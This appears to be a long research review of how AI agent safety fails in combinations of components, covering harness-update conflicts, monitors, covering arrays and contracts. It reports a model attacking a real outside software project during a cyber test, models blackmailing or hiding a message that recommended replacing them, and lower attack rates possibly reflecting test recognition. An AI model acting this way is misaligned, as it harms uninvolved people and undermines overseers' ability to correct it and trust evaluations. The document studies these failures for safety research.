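The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on tests of components, but it does not show how common interaction failures are. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which models used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step with joint prerequisites. This figure does not measure how often safety fails, because most joint prerequisites are harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

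The framework also simplifies safety by treating every subset of a safe set as safe, which means that adding a capability can never make an unsafe system safe. In practice, developers add monitors and confirmation steps to make unsafe systems safe.

If the rules are known, a program can quickly work out everything that a set of capabilities makes possible. Discovering the rules is harder. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe, meaning unsafe but safe if any one capability is removed, is also computationally hard (coNP-complete). This can't be right unless P equals NP, because a program only has to check the set itself and each version with one capability missing.

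### Measuring the conflicts between updates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for interaction failures in working agents (*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, 2026). An agent's harness is the software around the language model, including stored memories, standing instructions (prompts) and tools. Some agents now update these parts themselves as they gain experience.

The paper illustrates the danger with a banking example. One update adds Bob to the group of people authorised to use the company's accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant to share with him.

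To find real cases, the researchers took pairs of updates to different parts of the harness and ran the same request in four configurations:

| Configuration | What counts as an interaction failure |
|---|---|
| Neither update | The agent is safe |
| First update only | The agent is safe and still does the task |
| Second update only | The agent is safe and still does the task |
| Both updates | The agent violates the safety rule |

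A pair of updates was eligible only if the first three runs went as required. For groups of three updates, the researchers ran all eight configurations, and the seven without all three updates had to be acceptable. They also inspected the agents' actions for evidence that a violation came from the combination. The agents produced all the updates with published methods for learning from experience, and none came from an attacker.

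| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14%) | 138 | 15 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) | 9 | not analysed |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

At least in these runs, the 18 failures among triples have an interaction order of three, so a tester who checked every update and every pair would have found nothing wrong.

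### What the failure rates can't tell us

Zhang and colleagues did not try to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems, and their rates would be a poor guide. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B, which is far behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model might detect that two updates conflict, or it might find more ways to combine them.

The cases also varied little. The AgentDojo experiment used 60 versions of one kind of request, a refund calculation. The agent had one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update, and each pair included the tool, so the 157 eligible cases come from at most ten different pairs of updates. A few bad pairs could account for all 22 failures. Pairs on the other two benchmarks also seem to have combined a tool with a memory or a prompt, so we can learn little from the results about conflicts between memories and prompts.

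Agent Security Bench is more varied, with 47 tasks for agents in ten roles, including finance, medicine and education. Its lower rate may be more typical of unrelated updates, although the researchers warn against comparing the benchmarks directly. Agent-SafetyBench had so few eligible pairs that the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

The failure rates cover only pairs that passed the initial checks, so they leave out updates that were already unsafe or unhelpful on their own. On AgentDojo, 26% of the 600 pairs passed, compared with 91% of the 1,362 pairs on Agent Security Bench.

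Chance is a more basic problem, because language models can act differently each time they run and the paper reports no repeated runs. Suppose an agent with the new tool had a 14% chance of misusing it, regardless of other changes to its harness. The researchers would discard the pairs in which it misused the tool during the single-update run. In 14% of the remaining pairs, it would still misuse the tool when both updates were present, which would look like an interaction failure. Inspecting the agent's actions makes this mistake less likely, but repeated runs would be stronger evidence. If the agent misused the tool 14% of the time with that update alone, 20 single-update runs would all be safe only about 5% of the time.

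The researchers also tested ways to catch the failures. One existing method re-evaluates the whole harness after every update, but it missed 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. It can find a conflict only if one of its test runs triggers it. The researchers' own monitor keeps a map of groups of updates that might interact, and checks an action when all the updates in a group are in use. It missed 2 of the 22 AgentDojo failures and 1 of the 21 failures on the other two benchmarks, while checking only 20–34% of actions.

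However, the monitor judged each action by the same criteria the researchers had used to define a failure. The result shows that a system can save effort by choosing when to check, but a deployed monitor would also have to recognise harms that nobody had defined in advance.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can also answer a safety-test question correctly, then fail to act on the same judgment during a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, investigated such a case after an incident in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The model instead tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

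According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models were off. The danger therefore depended on a combination of conditions, since the same conduct on an isolated network could not have reached those people or organisations.

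Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. In some runs the model continued the task with simulated tools. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

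With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but small or absent for the rest.

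This resembles the compositionality gap in factual questions, where a model knows two facts but fails to combine them. Here the model can judge that an action is harmful and can carry out a long task, but it does not reliably apply that judgment while working. One possible reason is that being asked whether an action is harmful prompts the model to consider harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued the attack included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

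That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI assistant must be bait, although many real programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training that they needed to test this.

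The length of the runs may have made the problem worse. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly answered that the person was simulated, which the evidence did not support. The pattern resembles self-conditioning, since the context contained more and more of the model's own attack, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

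The summary from the original incident had also carried forward the error of describing real people as "personas". The researchers replaced such wording with neutral language in all these runs, so that error cannot explain why the model continued. But every run began with an attack already under way, which may have made it harder for the model to stop. The researchers tested only cybersecurity challenges and warn that the results may not apply to other kinds of task.

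### When difficulty looks like restraint

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the models' reasoning in the runs where the attack went no further.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
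|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |

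GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but it means something different for each. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attempt one in an easier setting or with better tools. The length of a harmful plan protects against it in this way, but that protection can disappear as models become more capable. The researchers suggest that this loss of protection may partly explain why Mythos 5 attempted more attacks than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why OpenAI's two newer models attempted more than GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

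Anthropic's later models attempted far fewer attacks, but they were more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Their lower attack rates may therefore reflect better recognition of tests instead of better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in its reasoning in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes the targets are real.

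### Goal conflict and threat, separately and together

Researchers can find out which conditions lead a model to misbehave by varying them independently, as Zhang and colleagues did with updates. Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments varied whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for and whether the model was threatened with replacement. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement.

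*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), by another AISI team, extended this approach to 12 conditions. The team tested 23 models in 11 scenarios, some adapted from Anthropic's, and collected over 600,000 responses. The misconduct was often milder than blackmail. In one scenario, an assistant that filtered a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

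Goal conflict had one of the largest effects, as did giving the model a goal, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but individual models varied a lot.

The main analysis measures the average effect of each condition, using this formula:

```
odds of misconduct = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)
```

Here *b* is the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each *c* depends on only one condition, so a condition multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other conditions are. Any failure caused by an interaction between conditions is therefore counted as an effect of the separate conditions.

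Suppose that a model misbehaves 1% of the time under a goal conflict alone, a threat alone or neither, but 20% of the time under both. With equal numbers of runs in each group, fitting the formula gives:

| Goal conflict | Threat | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% | 0.15% |
| Yes | No | 1% | 1.85% |
| No | Yes | 1% | 1.85% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 19.1% |

The fitted formula would imply that a threat alone multiplies the odds of misconduct by about 13, when a threat actually makes no difference without a goal conflict. The study's average effects therefore can't show whether goal conflict and threat are dangerous separately or mainly together. Its data could help answer this, because the researchers varied the conditions independently and published the transcripts.

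The way researchers build a scenario can also create the appearance of an interaction. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in their first versions, so they had to revise the scenarios until some appeared. If a researcher keeps revising a scenario that contains both a conflict and a threat until a model misbehaves, the wording will suit that combination, and removing either condition will probably reduce misconduct even if the condition itself had no influence. To limit this problem, which they call *circular analysis*, the team tested each revision on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models.

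### Scattered failures and consistent ones

Random errors make a long harmful plan less likely to work, but an agent that makes the same harmful choice every time could still complete it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of each kind by repeating the same task many times:

```
error = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error
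```

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. For a test that a model passes with probability *p*, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected squared error is 1 − *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the expected squared error, is *p*. An agent that breaks a rule in every run has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that breaks it in 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

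A system can therefore score high and still pose a serious risk. A violation that occurs at one step in 100,000 is almost pure variance, but it will probably happen at least once over 100,000 steps.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The more the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied from run to run. Because harder tasks take longer, they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as successful on average.

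This does not prove that length causes inconsistency. A model may write more on questions it was already likely to answer inconsistently, and giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The AISI replay is a counterexample, at least for one situation. With 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which would give an error-incoherence of 0. The model seems to have been pursuing its assigned task by means the task did not allow. The researchers' forecast allows for such failures, since they argue for more research on models that exploit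 badly specified goals.

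## How many combinations can testing cover, and what can be inferred about the rest?

Suppose an agent has 50 behaviours, each of which passes its own safety test. They form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. If the agent performs ten behaviours in a row, with repeats allowed, there are 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) possible sequences. At a thousand tests per second, running each sequence once would take about three million years.

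The number of combinations also keeps growing if the agent updates itself. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to combine memories, prompts and tools, which are three kinds of harness component. With *n* of each kind, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations that use at least two kinds. With 10 of each, there are 1,300 combinations, and one new memory adds 120. With 100 of each, there are 1,030,000, and one new memory adds 10,200.

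### What "untestable" can mean

People who call the space of combinations untestable may mean that nobody can test every combination, that nobody can draw a fair sample of the combinations that will occur in use, or that nobody can reliably infer anything about the untested combinations from the tested ones. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

Nobody can test every ten-step sequence, but one machine could test every pair in about four days at five minutes per test. It is also possible to know how a system behaves without testing it exhaustively. For example, a proof can cover all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs to a program that adds two 64-bit numbers.

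If testers sample 3,000 tasks at random from real use and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 1,000 leads to one, however many combinations are possible. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a violation. A random sample of real use is also hard to get. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) describes how software that has worked well can suddenly fail when it gains many users, because the new accounts and transactions contain combinations that had never occurred before. Attackers look for the worst combinations instead of choosing at random, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

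Drawing conclusions about untested combinations requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones. Without one, a single sequence among the 10¹⁷ could be dangerous even if all the others passed testing. If the assumption is strong enough, a handful of tests can be sufficient to draw conclusions about the rest.

### Every pair in nine runs

Ordinary software provides the best evidence that limited testing can work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) promotes a method based on *covering arrays*. A factor is a condition that the tester varies, and a covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any *t* factors. This one has *t* = 2 and covers five features of an agent:

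| Run | Memory | Web search | Email | Payments | File editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on |

For any two columns, each of the four on/off settings appears in at least one run. Memory and email, for example, are both off in run 1 and both on in run 4, while only memory is on in run 2 and only email is on in run 5. The six runs cover all 40 pairwise settings (ten pairs with four settings each), whereas testing every combination of the five features would take 32 runs.

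Nine runs are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair among 50 features. In the first run, every feature is off. Each feature is then on in five of the other eight runs, with a different set of five for each feature. There are 56 such sets, enough for 50 features. Any two of these sets overlap, so some run has both features on. Because the sets are different but the same size, each feature is also on in some run where the other is off.

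According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination of *n* factors with *v* values each grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*. It therefore grows slowly as factors are added, but much faster as *v* or *t* increases. Covering every six-way combination of factors with five values each takes at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests.

No run in the table has memory, web search and payments on together, so these tests would miss a failure that needs all three. Whether that matters depends on how common such failures are. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers studied failures from sources such as 15 years of medical device recalls and a large database system. They found that one or two conditions triggered most failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and none needed more than six, a pattern they call the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page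 last updated in June 2025, reports that nobody has since found a failure that needs more than six conditions.

If the rule holds for a system, testing every six-way combination is as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that finding every defect is not guaranteed. Several studies support the rule. In them, tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, although exhaustive testing is possible only for fairly small input spaces. These studies are better evidence than records of past failures, which are not enough to establish the rule because a failure that needs seven conditions is rare and hard to diagnose.

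The method also works in industry. Kuhn and colleagues describe an avionics demonstration in which a computer generated 47,040 tests in 75 seconds. The tests took 2.6 hours to run and analyse, and they exposed every defect the engineers had planted. In eight pilot projects at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, the method cut testing costs by about 20%.

The *small-scope hypothesis* is a similar assumption, about small inputs instead of small numbers of factors. It says that most bugs show up on some small example, such as a network of three computers, so testers can try every small case and skip the large ones. In an experiment on generating tests for software specifications, *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) found little benefit in going beyond size 3. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives a reason: some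 programs do "essentially the same thing" on a smaller version of the input. For example, a five-line routine that searches a list is unlikely to work for every list of up to 1,007 items and fail at 1,008. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes a theorem that gives a threshold size for some logical formulas. If no counterexample exists at that size, none exists at all, so checking that size amounts to a proof.

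### Does the bet carry over to neural networks?

Both assumptions rely on how people write programs. A condition in a program, such as NIST's example "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", usually mentions only a few quantities, and the same loop handles short and long lists. Nobody writes such conditions into a neural network, so its output can depend on many parts of the input at once, and it may not treat long inputs like short ones. The models that Dai and Fan tested counted exactly up to some limit and then guessed. In the threshold model of noise, accuracy can be almost perfect on short tasks and poor on longer ones.

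Many weak influences can also add up to a failure that pairwise tests would miss. Suppose the odds of a violation are normally 1 in 10,000, and each of seven conditions triples them. With two conditions present, the violation rate is 0.09%, so 100 tests of a pair would have a 91% chance of showing no violations. With all seven present, the rate is 18%. Because each condition triples the odds regardless of the others, a tester could predict this rate from accurate measurements of the rates for single conditions. But those measurements would take tens of thousands of tests per condition, and pass-or-fail results from small samples would not reveal the pattern.

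The most varied benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used gives an idea of how the number of failures might change with the number of components involved. Among updates that had passed every smaller test, 1.53% of pairs and 0.52% of triples failed. Applying those rates to 50 components gives:

| | Combinations | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,225 | 1.53% | 19 |
| Triples | 19,600 | 0.52% | 102 |

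This illustration is not a forecast, because the rates come from one older model and a particular set of tasks, and the rate for triples is based on only three failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or roughly 20 to 300 failing triples. Still, the number of failures can rise even as the rate falls. Fifty components form 16 times as many triples as pairs, so the rate would have to fall sixteenfold to keep the number of failures level.

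The numbers do not necessarily conflict with the interaction rule, which describes the failures people encounter rather than all that exist. If each component is active in 10% of tasks, independently of the others, the average task activates 0.19 failing pairs and 0.10 failing triples. Users would then encounter pairwise failures almost twice as often as three-way failures, even though there are five times as many failing triples as failing pairs. If each component is active in half of all tasks, the averages are 4.7 failing pairs and 12.7 failing triples. Agents that use many components at once may therefore not follow the pattern NIST found in ordinary software.

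Covering arrays also assume that a faulty combination fails every time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) notes that faults in machine learning may not be reproducible, so testing each combination once may not be enough. In the nine-run array for 50 features, any two features are on together in at least two runs. If a pair causes a violation 10% of the time, the array might have only a 19% chance of revealing it. Repeating the array 15 times, for 135 runs, raises that chance to at least 96%. If the pair causes a violation only 0.1% of the time, a 95% chance of seeing one could take about 13,500 runs.

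### Which factors should testers vary?

A covering array needs a list of factors. For most software, the settings and input fields can serve as that list, but a language model can receive any text, and there is no agreed list of what in a text might affect its behaviour. Even the 50 behaviours in the example depend on how a tester chose to separate one behaviour from another.

The interaction order of a failure depends on how the tester chooses the factors. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs, using five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. If a tester treats the image change and the text change as two factors with 20 values each, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If the tester treats the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, there are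 four factors, and 25 tests cover every pair. A failure that requires blur at a particular strength and typing errors at a particular strength involves two factors under the first choice and four under the second. NIST's limit of six factors therefore has no definite meaning for a neural network until someone chooses the factors.

Cody and colleagues showed how much a single factor can matter. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and its position on a map that another network had learned from the images. They counted an image as *uncovered* if any two of its factor values had never occurred together in training.

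When images were rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the covered images but only 18% of the uncovered ones, so the measure identified harder images. But in early experiments without the learned map, coverage did not correlate with errors, because the other three factors hardly change when an image rotates. The share of new pairs in the rotated images was also a poor guide to overall difficulty. It stayed between 5% and 10% as the rotation increased, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%.

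Testers can also list the features by hand. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) describe language model inputs by features such as topic, style of persuasion and share of misspelled words. They calculate that eight features with five values each would give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Their safety test had only 5,600 combinations, few enough to run in about eight hours. But another language model writes the prompt for each combination, and many different prompts could fit the same description. A pass therefore shows only that the tested model handled one of those prompts safely.

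STELLAR's search keeps the prompts that come closest to causing a failure and recombines their features, rather than covering every combination. On average, it found 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods. But a search that finds no failures doesn't show how many remain.

### Predicting untested combinations

According to *TESTNAV* (2026), the image benchmark ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of damage separately, at five strengths each. That makes 95 conditions, and testing every pair of different kinds at every combination of strengths would add 4,275. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the results for combinations from fewer tests.

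The multiplication rule gives a simple prediction if the changes affect the network independently. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) do not rely on that assumption. They run every test with one or two changes, then train a statistical model on the results to predict the results of tests with three or four. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, 91 tests (including one with no changes) are enough to predict the other 125.

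Arif and colleagues tried this method on four image tasks and one language task. Its predictions of average accuracy were off by less than 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer network runs than exhaustive testing. For combinations of three severe changes, where errors matter most, the predicted average was off by up to 11 percentage points. They warn that the method can fail when three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs do not reveal, and suggest running some three-way tests if this seems likely.

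Redhardt and colleagues found that networks can learn rules that extend to unseen combinations, which gives some reason to expect such predictions to work. But an error of a few percentage points is far too large for a safety property that allows no violations, or at most one in 10,000. Accurate averages also don't show which requests will fail.

Wan and Wang measured what such averages hide by running all 400 combinations of changes on each of 1,500 questions. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed for two Qwen models, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly both in their original form and after each of the 40 single changes. Yet many of those questions failed on at least one combination:

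| Tests that the question passed | Share that still failed on another combination |
|---|---|
| Original and all 40 single changes | 26–29% |
| Also the 25 strongest combinations | 11–14% |
| Also 100 combinations of equally strong changes, instead of the 25 | 7–8% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained mistaken characters, but "brown" when both changes were present. About 90% of these failures occurred again when the researchers repeated the tests, so chance explains few of them. The researchers also manually reviewed 71 failures and confirmed between 80% and 89% of them, depending on how strictly they judged the answers.

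Qwen2.5-VL passed some questions when the image and text changes were both at full strength, but failed them at weaker combinations. Pairing the strongest image changes with the second-strongest text changes exposed more than half of these questions. One reason is that the researchers generated the text errors separately at each strength, so a weaker version may alter different words.

They also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question:

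| How the tester chooses | Share of failing questions found, Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | about 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than either method that used information about where failures were likely. The most successful method needed no combined results from the model under test. But it missed a fifth of the failing questions, and all four models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Future models may also fail on different combinations than earlier models did.

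### Coverage of a safety test set

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for factors inside the language model instead of writing a list. It records the model's internal activity on 100 harmful prompts and uses the 64 main directions in which that activity varies as the factors. One of its six measures, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that at least one test prompt activates together.

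RACC is better than older coverage measures, which count how many of a network's units become active. Harmless prompts do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so adding them to a set of safety tests should hardly increase coverage. Yet adding them raised the average of the older measures by 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another. The average RACC measure rose by less than 1% on the first benchmark.

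The pairwise measure depends on how strongly a prompt must activate a direction for that direction to count as active. With the same threshold for three models, a basic set of harmful prompts covered nearly every pair of directions in Qwen-2.5-7B, but fewer than half in Vicuna and Llama 2. No further tests could have raised Qwen's score, although two other RACC measures gave the same test set only 42% and 51%. Wei and colleagues also propose setting the thresholds automatically from the 100 prompts. Even then, full coverage would only mean that every pair of directions had been active in some test. A danger not represented in the 100 prompts might not correspond to any direction.

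Coverage measures are more informative when the factors are known. NIST gives the example of a spacecraft test set that covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables. Engineers can use a coverage report to see which combinations are untested, then test them or stop the system from using them.

### Contracts instead of tests

A *component contract* states what a component guarantees when its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. If every component meets its contract, and each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next, the whole system has the desired property in every combination, without anyone having to test the combinations.

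Suppose an agent can read confidential files and send email. The file reader could label confidential text, and the email tool could refuse to send anything with that label. Engineers could prove that both tools follow these rules, but the agent could still summarise a file in its own words and leave out the label. A stricter contract would block all outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file, until its memory has been cleared. That rule doesn't depend on what the model does, so engineers could prove that it holds by checking only the code around the model. However, it would also block harmless email, and it wouldn't prevent leaks through any other channels the agent might have.

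For the model itself, engineers usually have to measure how often a contract holds instead of proving that it always does. If three components violate their contracts in 5%, 8% and 10% of tasks, all three contracts hold in at least 77% of tasks, regardless of how the failures are related. With 50 components that each fail in 0.1% of tasks, all 50 contracts hold in at least 95%.

Shared causes of failure make stronger guarantees difficult. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an example with three layers of protection for a language model agent. Its simplest bound is 77%. A second bound adds three times the rate at which any two layers fail together, which gives 86% when that rate is 3%. According to the paper, the second figure is misleading because it improves as the layers fail together more often. If all three layers rely on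 the same model, a single mistake can defeat them all.

The second bound also seems to be wrong as a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the three failure rates add up to 23%, which gives the 77%, and that all three layers fail together in 3% of tasks, with no other shared failures. Adding the rates counts each of those tasks three times instead of once, so the correction should be 6 percentage points, not 9. The true figure would then be 83%, below the supposed minimum of 86%.

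### Allowing only tested combinations

Operators could instead limit an agent to combinations that have passed testing. If the agent can use at most two of its 50 components in a task, 1,225 tests cover every pair. If it can use up to three, testing every pair and triple takes 20,825 tests, or about 72 days on one machine at five minutes per test. Repeating each test to catch occasional failures would multiply that time.

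This limit applies only to the factors on the operator's list. Users could still phrase their requests in any way, and the agent could still perform its actions in many orders. Something the agent stores in memory while using one component can also affect a later task that uses another, so operators would have to clear the memory between tasks or treat its contents as another factor. They would also have to repeat some tests after every update, and the agent would be less useful for tasks that nobody had planned.

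Operators can also check combinations as they arise, which avoids testing those that never occur. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, checking every action added 80 to 140 seconds per task. Their monitor, which checks only some actions, added 20 to 33 seconds. On the banking tasks, even checking every action missed one of the 22 failures.
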